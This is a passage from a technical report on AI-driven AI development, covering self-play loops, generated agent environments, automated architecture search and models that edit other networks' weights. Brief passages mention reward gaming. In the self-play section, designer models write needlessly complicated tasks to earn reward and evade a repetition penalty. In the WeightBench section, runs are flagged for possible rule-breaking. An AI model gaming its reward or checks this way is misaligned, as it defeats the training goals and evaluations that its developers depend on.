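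Measuring progress this way takes a lot of compute. One SOAR run, for a model with only 3 billion parameters, used 32 data-centre GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Sundaram and colleagues argue that extra compute doesn't explain their result, because making four times as many attempts at the hard problems helped less than SOAR did. But an ordinary student run took about 96 GPU-hours, so even a run with four times as many attempts probably used far less compute than SOAR.

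### Why the loops stall

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began its main decline in round 9. Four common warning signs, including the variety of the model's outputs, fluctuated without showing that anything was wrong.

They proposed another sign, which measures how much new material each round contains. A small language model trains on the questions and answers from one round. The measure is its average loss on the next round's text minus its average loss on the text it trained on. If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, this difference equals

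KL(new ‖ old) + *H*(new) − *H*(old)

where KL is the divergence of the new text from the old, and *H* is entropy, a measure of variety. In the 15-round run, the difference reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. The researchers suggest stopping when it stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

The measure has two weaknesses. A drop in variety can cancel out real changes in the text, so a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the two rounds are the same. A high value shows only that the text is unfamiliar, and nonsense would also score high.

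Questions can also look varied while requiring the same skill. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so a challenger could avoid it by changing a question about trains into one about pumps, or by reusing a question from an earlier round. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this "Diversity Illusion". Its method stores earlier questions and compares the skills that questions require, using code to represent those skills. This may not work for subjects that are hard to express as code.

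The designer can set useless tasks even when solutions are checked exactly. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that during long runs the designer still learns to write artificially complicated problems, which earn it rewards but don't help the solver. They added a third role, a guide, which scores each invented problem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to the real problems the solver hasn't yet solved. The same language model plays all three roles.

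With this change, the loop kept improving for much longer than R-Zero. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the highest solve rate the researchers projected for their best ordinary reinforcement-learning method. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems in the proof language Lean 4 than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each. The larger model had no comparable training run on these problems, so the result is stronger evidence of what long, focused practice can achieve than that the smaller model is better in general.

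Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, explain how such growth could continue. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected and the prover meets certain assumptions, a designer that follows links at random can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But most of these proofs could still be trivial variations, so they propose a measure of diversity that would steer the designer away from needlessly complicated theorems.

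Keeping the tasks useful is even harder when nothing can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that designers tend to choose tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Without a reliable success rate, they may also swing between trivial and impossible tasks. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that completely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't need to be completely closed. Nobody yet knows how much outside information they need.

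### Environments for agents

An agent that books travel or repairs software needs an environment, not just a question and an answer. The environment must include tools, files or databases, rules for how the agent's actions change them, and a way to check the result. Designer models now write many of these environments. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes a system that starts from a written description, plans the tools and the information they act on, and writes a working program. According to *ASTRA* (2026), the system also generates scenarios and rules for checking whether the agent succeeded.

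The other approach is to have a language model simulate how the environment responds to each action. This takes less programming, but an environment written as code follows the same rules every time and makes success easier to check. To tie generated environments more closely to reality, *Agent-World* (2026) starts from descriptions of real software tools and builds matching databases from the web. It then creates checkable tasks of increasing difficulty.

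Developers already train large models this way. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training tasks built from bug reports and feature requests in real software projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. An automated system installed each project and worked out how to run its tests, and a language model wrote code to interpret the results. An agent's work could then be checked with the tests that failed before the original change and passed after it. A second system invented tasks for agents that work through a command line.

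*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between adding variety through new tasks in an existing environment and through new environments with different rules. Simply adding more may not help much. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared three sources of practice for a software agent: existing environments, ordinary generated ones, and environments modified to target the agent's current weaknesses. With equal numbers of environments, the agent solved 52.1% of test problems after using existing ones and 50.4% after using ordinary generated ones, and it did best after using the targeted ones. The agent drew on a growing collection of skills extracted from its practice, while its model's weights stayed the same.

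Other systems adjust the tasks during training. In GenEnv, which *ASTRA* also describes, the generator matches the difficulty to the agent's current ability. *Agent0* (2025) pairs a model that sets problems with one that solves them using tools, both made from the same base model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that search for information. As the solver improves, the model that sets the questions gets less reward for simple ones, so it shifts towards questions that take several searches to answer. The system uses no human-written training questions, but it depends on an outside search tool.

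Real tools can fail or return incomplete information, but generated environments often leave out these faults. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) warns that agents trained in idealised environments may be poorly prepared for them. A designer model could add faults deliberately, but only if it could identify which ones matter.

### What stays fixed

People still decide what kind of task a designer model may invent. Absolute Zero's designer could choose any program that passed the safety and consistency checks, but Zhao and colleagues had fixed the three types of exercise. R-Zero instructed its challenger to write competition mathematics problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

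People also choose the checker, whether it is Python, a majority vote or a set of software tests. SOAR's teacher did not need to write correct answers because its reward came from real problems with known answers, which were its only measure of progress.

Finally, people choose the test that shows whether the target has improved. Common warning signs, such as the variety of the model's outputs, did not reveal R-Zero's decline. The measure that Wang, Li and colleagues devised did predict it, but they needed a test with known answers to show that accuracy had fallen. Minor rules can also have a large effect. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated questions, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8, a loss of about half its gain from training.

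## Architectures and learning rules found by AI search

A designer model can also change the target's architecture or the learning rule that sets its weights. It is hard to tell from a design alone how well it will learn, so the designer has to search by trial and error:

1. Propose a change to the network or the training algorithm.
2. Train a small version of the result.
3. Score it, usually by its loss, its test results or its speed.
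4. Keep or discard the change, then use the record of past attempts to choose the next one.

What such a search can find depends on its search space (the changes the designer may propose), its score and its budget.

### From menus to code

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to design others, an approach called neural architecture search. The designer network picked settings from a list written by people, such as the size of the filters in each layer of an image classifier, and was rewarded according to the classifier's accuracy after training. AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, had a much freer search space. It evolved whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. Working on tiny tasks, it rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them, which was already decades old.

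Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, describe most automated design as optimisation within a space that people have fixed, unlike the work of agents that rewrite their own scaffold. Language models have loosened this limit because they can write new components as code. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and the search space around it, which a conventional algorithm then searches. The agents in *OPTScientist* (2026) write optimisers in a small programming language, and one agent decides when to extend that language.

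### Learning the learning rule

In reinforcement learning, the learning rule determines how an agent's experience changes its weights. Many standard rules have the agent predict its future reward and learn from the errors in its predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that learned the rule itself, using only toy environments. The program found its own alternative to predicting future reward, and to the researchers' surprise, the resulting rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

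Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, present a much larger version called DiscoRL, which they published in *Nature*. Here the learning rule is itself a neural network, the *meta-network*. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent tries to reduce. In simplified form, an agent with weights *θ* and a meta-network with weights *η* change as follows:

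*θ*′ = *θ* − *a*∇*L*_*η*(*θ*)

*η*′ = *η* + *b*∇*J*(*θ*′)

The first line is ordinary training on the loss *L* that the meta-network defines, and *a* and *b* set the size of the steps. The second line uses the agent's performance *J* after training. Because *θ*′ depends on *η*, the program can calculate which small change to the rule would have produced a better agent. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn by a random rule. The program then improves the rule using results from a large population of agents, each in its own environment.

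The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, gives the budget for the best Disco57 rule as about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. Oh and colleagues then used the rule unchanged to train new agents on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen (games) and DMLab-30 (3D tasks). They added these collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it.

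Only the way of learning carried over, so each new agent still had to learn its game from scratch. The evidence also comes mainly from agents that learn alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that when two agents learn together, every update to one changes the conditions under which the other learns.

In DiscoRL, the researchers gave each agent extra predictions to make but did not specify what they should mean. By the end, these predictions carried information about coming events, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would soon be. The researchers had deliberately allowed new kinds of prediction, and any that helped an agent earn reward raised the score.

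### Cheaper training for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that searches through programs. Two Gemini models propose changes to the code, automatic tests run and score each new program, and the models next see programs selected from a database. The search can cover an entire codebase, as long as the results can be scored automatically.

AlphaEvolve's changes to Gemini's own training software were scored on speed. It found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving is small because the operation takes up only about 5% of training time, if the two figures are exact. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used routine for computing attention, by up to 32.5%. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average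 of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google made these measurements itself, but it had been using the scheduling rule for over a year when it announced them.

A faster way to do the same multiplication could give Gemini new abilities only indirectly, if Google used the saved compute for more training. A single 1% saving helps very little, since it would take about 69 of them in succession to halve the compute needed for a training run.

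### New designs for linear attention

Several searches have tried to improve linear attention. In a standard transformer, each token attends to all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, which takes less compute but can lose details. In a design called DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix *S*. Each token provides a key *k*, which acts as a label, and a value *v* to store under it. The memory then changes by

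*S* ← *S* + *β*(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ

Here *Sk* is what the memory already returns for that label. The update corrects part of the error, and *β* sets the strength of the correction.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ASI-Arch, a system that searches for improvements to DeltaNet. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 generated designs as code, drawing on earlier results and summaries of about 100 research papers. A third of each design's score came from its training loss, a third from benchmarks and a third from a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

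The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, using about half of a total budget of 20,000 GPU-hours. A total of 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five designs with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design.

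The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. The results are too modest for that comparison. The best design scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet, while one of the five finalists gained only 0.07 points and still scored below Mamba2. The average gain was 0.29 points on tests not used in the search, compared with 0.77 on the tests used to guide it. Some of these differences may be noise, since Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than the original in the same comparison.

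The comparison also favoured the new designs because every model trained on the same amount of text. The finalists trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more text.

Xu and colleagues stress that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. But a design counted as a success if it beat a fixed standard, so many small variations on one good idea would produce the same trend. When Xu and colleagues asked a language model where the ideas in the 105 best designs came from, it attributed 48.6% to the human literature, 44.8% to earlier experiments and only 6.6% to original thought. They consider this appropriate for such a specialised field, and human researchers also rely heavily on earlier work. Design rules drawn from the DeltaNet experiments raised the average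 score of another architecture, GLA, by 2.05 points, though two others gained no more than 0.35.

A later paper, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extends this approach to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture results repeat the figures of 1,773 and 105, so they do not independently confirm the earlier results.

A stronger result came in 2026, from a far smaller number of experiments. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used 16 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave each agent a background in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and its own private notes. The agents could change how the memory stored, updated and retrieved information, but not the network's depth or width. In 80 rounds they produced 63 designs that reached training, each with about 150 million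 parameters. Each design's score was

*U* = ⅓[(*L*₀ − *L*)/*s*_*L* + (*Q* − *Q*₀)/*s*_*Q* + (*R* − *R*₀)/*s*_*R*]

where *L* is the loss, *Q* the accuracy on common-sense questions and *R* the accuracy at retrieving facts from earlier in a text. The zeros mark the scores of Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from 2026 that served as the baseline. Each *s* is a fixed scale based on how much that measure varied in preliminary experiments, so that no measure dominates.

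The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector to GDN2's matrix memory. The vector holds information relevant to every query. For each new token, the network updates the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct only the remaining error. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which lowered the loss but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another agent noticed this and reversed the order.

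Liu and colleagues gave each design the same training compute, which makes their comparison fairer than the one for ASI-Arch. They then retrained CFDN and GDN2 with 1.3 billion parameters. In this table, perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better:

| Test | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
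| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval, artificial texts | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Retrieval, real texts | – | – | 32.5% | 33.4% |

CFDN performed best in every comparison at the larger size, by modest margins. How the team was organised also seemed to matter. The full system reached a score of 1.04, compared with 0.54 when the agents had no assigned backgrounds and 0.56 when they lost their private notes after each round. Each score came from a single search, though, so a lucky idea could account for much of the difference.

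### What the score can detect

CFDN's better retrieval does not count as emergent, because improving retrieval was the agents' explicit objective. A search can select a new ability only if its score reflects that ability. Other abilities can appear only as side effects, or because the search made training efficient enough for a larger run to produce them.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by running a second search that scored designs on language modelling alone. The winning design had a much better perplexity than CFDN on one of the two test texts (46.4 compared with 52.3). But it did worse than CFDN on the other text, on common-sense questions (42.3% compared with 43.3%) and on retrieval (26.7% compared with 29.8%). Its retrieval score was still slightly higher than GDN2's 25.8%, so selecting for language modelling may have improved retrieval a little.

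A search guided by average loss can miss a new capability. Suppose a 4,000-token text contains one token that the model can predict only by retrieving an earlier fact. If a new design raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%, the loss on it falls by 4.5, but the average loss over the text falls by only about 0.001. When average losses are around 3, a search would hardly detect the change. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a similar problem in real training. Its pretraining runs, on models with about a billion parameters, all finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the best benchmark score.

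The indirect route, through more efficient training, usually requires large gains. The jump in three-digit addition, for example, came between two models that differed 13-fold in size. A gain of a few per cent would matter only to a model already close to such a jump, although many small gains can add up.

A search can find something new when its score measures exactly what the search is meant to achieve. AlphaEvolve redesigned parts of a training procedure, including its optimiser, starting weights and loss function, and the new procedure found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. According to Google DeepMind, this improved on the best known method for this case, which dated from 1969. People chose the problem, and a program could check the answer and count the multiplications.

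### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Even a score that includes the right ability won't measure it if the test models are too small to show it. ASI-Arch's search included eight benchmarks, on which a 20-million-parameter DeltaNet averaged 32.05%. Random guessing would average about 32%, judging by the number of options per question. With 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet averaged 55.8% on the same benchmarks. During the search, the benchmarks therefore barely measured most of the abilities they measure in a useful model.

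Chance makes this worse, because an ability may appear in only some of the small runs, as in the addition experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues. Suppose that one architecture acquires an ability in 2% of small runs and a better one in 6%. If a search trains each once, both will fail 92% of the time, and the results will not show which is better. Hundreds of runs of each design could reveal the difference, but then using small models would save much less compute.

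Short training runs can mislead in the same way. Mainly to save compute, *GREMLIN* trained its agents for at most a million steps, compared with 20 million to 200 million for DiscoRL's agents. A learning rule whose benefits appear late would look poor in such a short test, as would a network that generalizes only long after fitting its training data (grokking).

ASI-Arch discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably meant that the network had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This safeguard was sensible, but it would also have discarded a real breakthrough of that size.

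The evidence on whether small-scale gains carry over to larger models is mixed. Improvements in general prediction seem to transfer fairly well, as CFDN's lower perplexity did. *AutoData* (2026) reports that an agent's recipes for selecting pretraining data, found by testing on a small GPT-2 model, also worked at several larger scales. *ArchSpace* predicted the losses of much longer training runs from shorter ones with an average error of about 1%. This error is about as large as the spread between its runs, but every prediction was too high, so the order of the runs might still be predictable.

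Gains in particular abilities transfer less reliably. CFDN led GDN2 by 21 percentage points in the quick retrieval test that guided the search. The lead fell to 4 points in the full test, which required the model to write out its answers, and to 0.4 points with 1.3 billion parameters. On common-sense questions, however, CFDN went from slightly behind to almost two points ahead. Scale also affected retrieval far more than design did, since GDN2's own score rose by 41 points between the two sizes.

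These checks cover only designs that had already done well at small scale. ASI-Arch promoted a design only after it beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues scaled up their highest scorer. Researchers would have to train a sample of the rejected designs at full size to find out how many good ones such searches miss.

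## Writing a network's weights directly

Architecture searches still have to train every design they propose. A designer model could instead write the target network's weights itself. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a blog post in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of several small networks. In what they called *weight-space programming*, a general-purpose language model follows a description in ordinary language to read or change another network's weights without gradient descent (the usual training procedure).

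Parts of the idea are older. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) recalls the "fast weight programmers" of 1992, in which one network produced the weights of another. But the first network had to learn that job through gradient descent, whereas Astra is an ordinary commercial model. Compilers such as Tracr (2023) use fixed rules to turn programs written in a special language into transformer weights.

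Takehi and colleagues never allowed Astra to use gradient descent or a training loop, but its access otherwise varied. When identifying game-playing networks, it had only the raw weights and a note of what each group of inputs represented. When writing them, it had to give all the weights in a single reply, without running any code. For language models it could use Python, and in some experiments it could also run the network a limited number of times.

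*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Astra named the games that four small networks played (Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway) and repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to agree with users), but it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

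### A model that could not finish its answers

The most widely reported experiment was on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the model reasoned about mathematics, it tended to repeat itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes how Astra fixed this problem. Astra had a Python environment and practice problems from two mathematics training sets, and it could run the model for up to 50 rounds. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

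Astra traced the repetition to layers 15 and 19. Each layer adds a list of numbers to the network's running state, and a particular pattern in that list, called a direction, went with the looping. In general, if a layer adds *y* and the unwanted direction is *u*, scaled to length 1, an edit can weaken it by making the layer add

*y* − *λ*(*u*·*y*)*u*

instead. The product *u*·*y* measures how much of the pattern is in *y*, and *λ* sets how much of it to remove. Astra changed only some of the weights in each layer, so its edit need not match this formula exactly. In total it changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model:

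| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row largely explains the others. Before the edit, the model finished only about 7% of its answers to the MATH-500 problems, so its score of 7.9% was about as high as it could get. Afterwards it finished about 67%, and 48.1% of all its answers were right, or roughly seven in ten of those it finished. The score rose because the model finished far more answers, not because the ones it finished became more accurate. Since most of them were right, it must already have known the mathematics. The rise in IFEval fits this explanation, because an edit aimed at mathematics would hardly have taught the model to follow instructions.

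Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian report, explains that Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single local cause that an edit could remove. Gemma mostly lacked the skill that Qwen already had but was prevented from using.

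Even the Qwen result may depend on the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. Presumably the model loops less under those settings, so there is less to repair.

### Networks written from nothing

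In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the source code of a miniature version, played on a 10-by-10 grid, and asked for the 20,486 weights of a network that could play it. Every weight started at zero. Astra's network scored 517. The best network of the same design that they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 25 after 500 million steps.

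That comparison makes Astra look better than it would against a stronger baseline. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, note that other researchers reached about 679 on this game with better-tuned PPO, although the scores may not be directly comparable. It is remarkable that a network Astra wrote in one reply, without testing it, worked at all. Astra also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights that plays Go, and this time it was allowed to run the network up to 50 times.

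Most of the Breakout network's weights are zero, with only 815 exceptions. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a new network and had two language models work out how it plays. Two units in the first layer detect which way the ball is moving. Four more calculate where it will come down, allowing for any bounces off the sides, and the second layer steers the paddle there. Many of the weights are in the hundreds, so the units that determine the paddle's movement act as on/off switches. The bricks don't affect the output, since a paddle that always meets the ball will break them anyway.

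Each of the two language models translated this network back into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Ordinary training spreads a computation over nearly all the weights, and nobody could translate the result so neatly.

Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions that the researchers had made up, so it was not recalling a network from its training data. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) confirms this with an unpublished game. Given the game's rules, the strongest language models wrote networks that could play unseen levels. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that language models have also written a network that steers a real tractor.

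All of these tasks have a solution that somebody could write as a short program. Goworek and colleagues therefore also tried a task that doesn't have one, recognising handwritten digits. Astra had to write the network without seeing any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy, well above the 10% that guessing would give. But comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7%. Astra built detectors for strokes and loops, much as a person might, and they were too crude for real handwriting.

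Written networks also seem to be poor starting points for learning. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* reports that a single ordinary PPO update destroyed most of a written network's success. Further training is the most likely way for such a network to gain abilities its designer had not planned. If the network contains only what the designer could already express as a program, and loses most of that when it starts to learn, new capabilities are unlikely to emerge.

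Writing the weights directly may not save compute either. Goworek and colleagues note that running a frontier model to write a small network could well take more compute than training the network.

### How much the designer understands

Reading another network's weights would help a designer see what that network can do and what it lacks. In the game networks, each input weight corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. Goworek and colleagues found that a person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze at a glance in a heatmap of these weights' sizes.

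They then trained networks on three games of their own choosing. For Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles as they pop out of holes, Astra identified the nine holes and named the game every time. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the whacking action as one to avoid. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement almost exactly but missed the shooting, and called the game Frogger. Identifying where objects appear is useful, but changing a network's behaviour also requires identifying what each action does.

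Ahmed found a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He trained small image classifiers and gave Opus all their weights as text, without access to any tools. Opus was good at local calculations. For example, it correctly inferred from the running averages stored in one network that training had stopped after about three updates. It was much worse at identifying what the networks had learned. It said one network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, when that network had learned to recognise fast food. It also mistook a highly accurate satellite image classifier for an animal classifier.

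Ahmed's best test used a network that had actually learned CIFAR-10. He reordered its outputs so that the vehicles moved to new positions. Opus still grouped the vehicle outputs together, but it labeled them by the standard order and got them all wrong. It had used the memorized list of labels instead of working out what the outputs meant. Ahmed's tests were mostly single runs with a different model from Astra, so they don't refute the MIT results.

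The repairs may not show that Astra understood the network. As Ahmed points out, a designer may find a useful edit by search without such understanding. In the Qwen experiment, Astra had practice problems and 50 rounds of feedback, so it could have found the repairs partly by trial and error. That would not make the repaired model any worse, but it would make the method harder to use on large models, where each trial takes more compute.

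### Adding a skill the network lacked

Gemma's failure suggested that editing could only unblock skills. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, claim that it can also install new ones. Their designer model, Claude Opus 5.5, doesn't write the numbers one by one. It writes a program *p* that computes them:

*W*′ = *p*(*W*, *I*)

*W* is the target's current weights, *I* is information about the new task, and *W*′ is the edited weights. Opus could inspect and run the network but could not train it by gradient descent. In each session, it could submit candidate edits for up to eight checks. Each check counted how many new cases the edit fixed and how many old ones it broke. The system kept the best candidate that broke few old cases.

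Li and colleagues' clearest example uses SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. They trained a transformer on many such commands, but "jump" appeared only by itself. The transformer could combine "walk", "look" and "run" with words like "twice", but it got every combination with "jump" wrong.

A network stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar words usually have similar lists. The program moved the embedding of "jump" to the average of the embeddings of "walk", "look" and "run". If a network had only two numbers per word and those three words were at (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 2), "jump" would move to (2, 2). The program also wrote a new row of output weights, which let the network output the action JUMP. The network could then process "jump twice" the way it already processed "walk twice".

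The edit changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 0% to 99.8%, without affecting the old commands. Training the network on examples generated from SCAN's grammar worked about as well (99.6%) but changed 152,718 weights. A harder edit, for a network that had learned "around left" but not "around right", changed 25,056 weights and raised accuracy from 17.6% to 89.6%.

This is impressive engineering, but it isn't emergence. Li and colleagues gave Opus the grammar, which states exactly how "jump" should combine with other words, and the program was written to produce that one result. The network already had the machinery for combining verbs, but "jump" was not connected to it. On the scale from copying the designer to exceeding it, the result is a new combination of known skills. It goes further than the Qwen repair because, before the edit, the network had no working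 way to use "jump" in a longer command.

The second example came with no written rule. Li and colleagues used a simulated agent that had learned to walk to a named object but had never picked anything up. They gave Opus eight demonstrations of picking up an object, along with 64 steps from the old task. The edited agent succeeded 98.4% of the time and was still as good at the old task. It did just as well with colours and types of object not in the demonstrations. Training the agent to imitate the same eight demonstrations achieved a success rate of at most 1.1% when the agent also had to keep its old skill.

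Gradient descent, however, had only the demonstrations, while Opus already knew a great deal about what "pick up" means and could link the new instruction to the navigation the agent had learned. Much of the new skill therefore came from the designer. This is an advantage for passing on abilities with very little data, but it is also a reason not to expect the method to produce abilities that the designer doesn't know about.

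The programs transfer to other networks better than the edits they produce. Li and colleagues also wrote programs that made image classifiers resistant to noise and low contrast. When they copied the changed weights into five independently trained networks, the benefit almost vanished, because each network stores what it has learned in a different arrangement. When they instead reran the programs, which measured each network afresh, the new networks gained 83–110% as much as the original on average. They could also add a second skill to an edited network without losing the first.

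### Edits against ordinary training

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) compared editing a model's weights directly with fine-tuning (further training on examples). They gave four frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding a word's opposite or adding 7 to a number. Each frontier model had to edit a small Qwen model so that the Qwen model could do the task with no examples in its prompt, and could run the Qwen model up to 50 times.

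In runs that finished, Opus 5.5's edits averaged 90.4%, compared with 86.5–88.2% for several kinds of fine-tuning. Counting unfinished runs lowers Opus's average to 80.5%. The designers also had an advantage because they knew these tasks and wrote themselves extra examples. When Skianis and Likas restricted Astra to the 16 examples, it scored 81.0%, worse than fine-tuning.

The edits were also brittle. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had written units that responded to the exact format of the prompt, and the accuracy of its edited models fell to 13% when the question was worded differently. The unedited model, with the examples in its prompt, still got 89% under the new wording. In a further test, the designers were told that four wordings would count towards their score. Average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, but the edits were much larger.

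Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested designers on 42 tasks in five groups. Each attempt gets a score of

*G* · e^(−2.23*D*) · (1 − 0.1*u*) · (1 − 0.1*c*)

where *G* is the improvement on the task, *D* the damage to other abilities, *u* the size of the edit and *c* the share of the compute budget used. A perfect repair that cost the model a tenth of its other abilities would get 0.8 at most. These are the results for the two strongest designers:

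| Group of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the repair tasks, and any run that an automatic audit flagged for possible rule-breaking scored zero until someone could review it, so the true scores may be higher. Still, the results agree with the other studies. The designers could read and write small networks, but none repaired language models nearly as well as gradient-based methods did.

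The third row matters most for a designer that wants to extend its target's abilities. In these tasks, some models, like Qwen, had a skill but were blocked from using it, while others had never learned it. Opus did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of model apart. A designer would therefore have to attempt the edit to find out, and might spend 20 hours on a model like Gemma.

### An unplanned ability in the designer

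The best candidate for an emergent capability in these experiments is Astra's own ability to write weights. Goworek and colleagues tested earlier models and found that this ability had developed in stages. When asked to identify the game each network played, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. By July 2026, Opus 5 identified 28 of 29 correctly. It could also write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the network it wrote scored about 31. Astra, released in September, was the first model that could reliably turn such a program into weights.

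Outside researchers reported the ability before OpenAI did, which suggests that nobody had set out to train it. Goworek and colleagues suspect that it came from reinforcement learning on programming, which rewards a model for breaking a long task into parts and reassembling them. They also think newer models have read more research on how networks work. Fazl Barez of Oxford University similarly says in the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

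OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to settle the matter. Models could write the programs about a generation before they could write the networks, so someone tracking both abilities might have predicted the second.

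## AI agents that run the whole training job

A designer model can also leave the weights to ordinary training and run the whole training job itself, as an agent.

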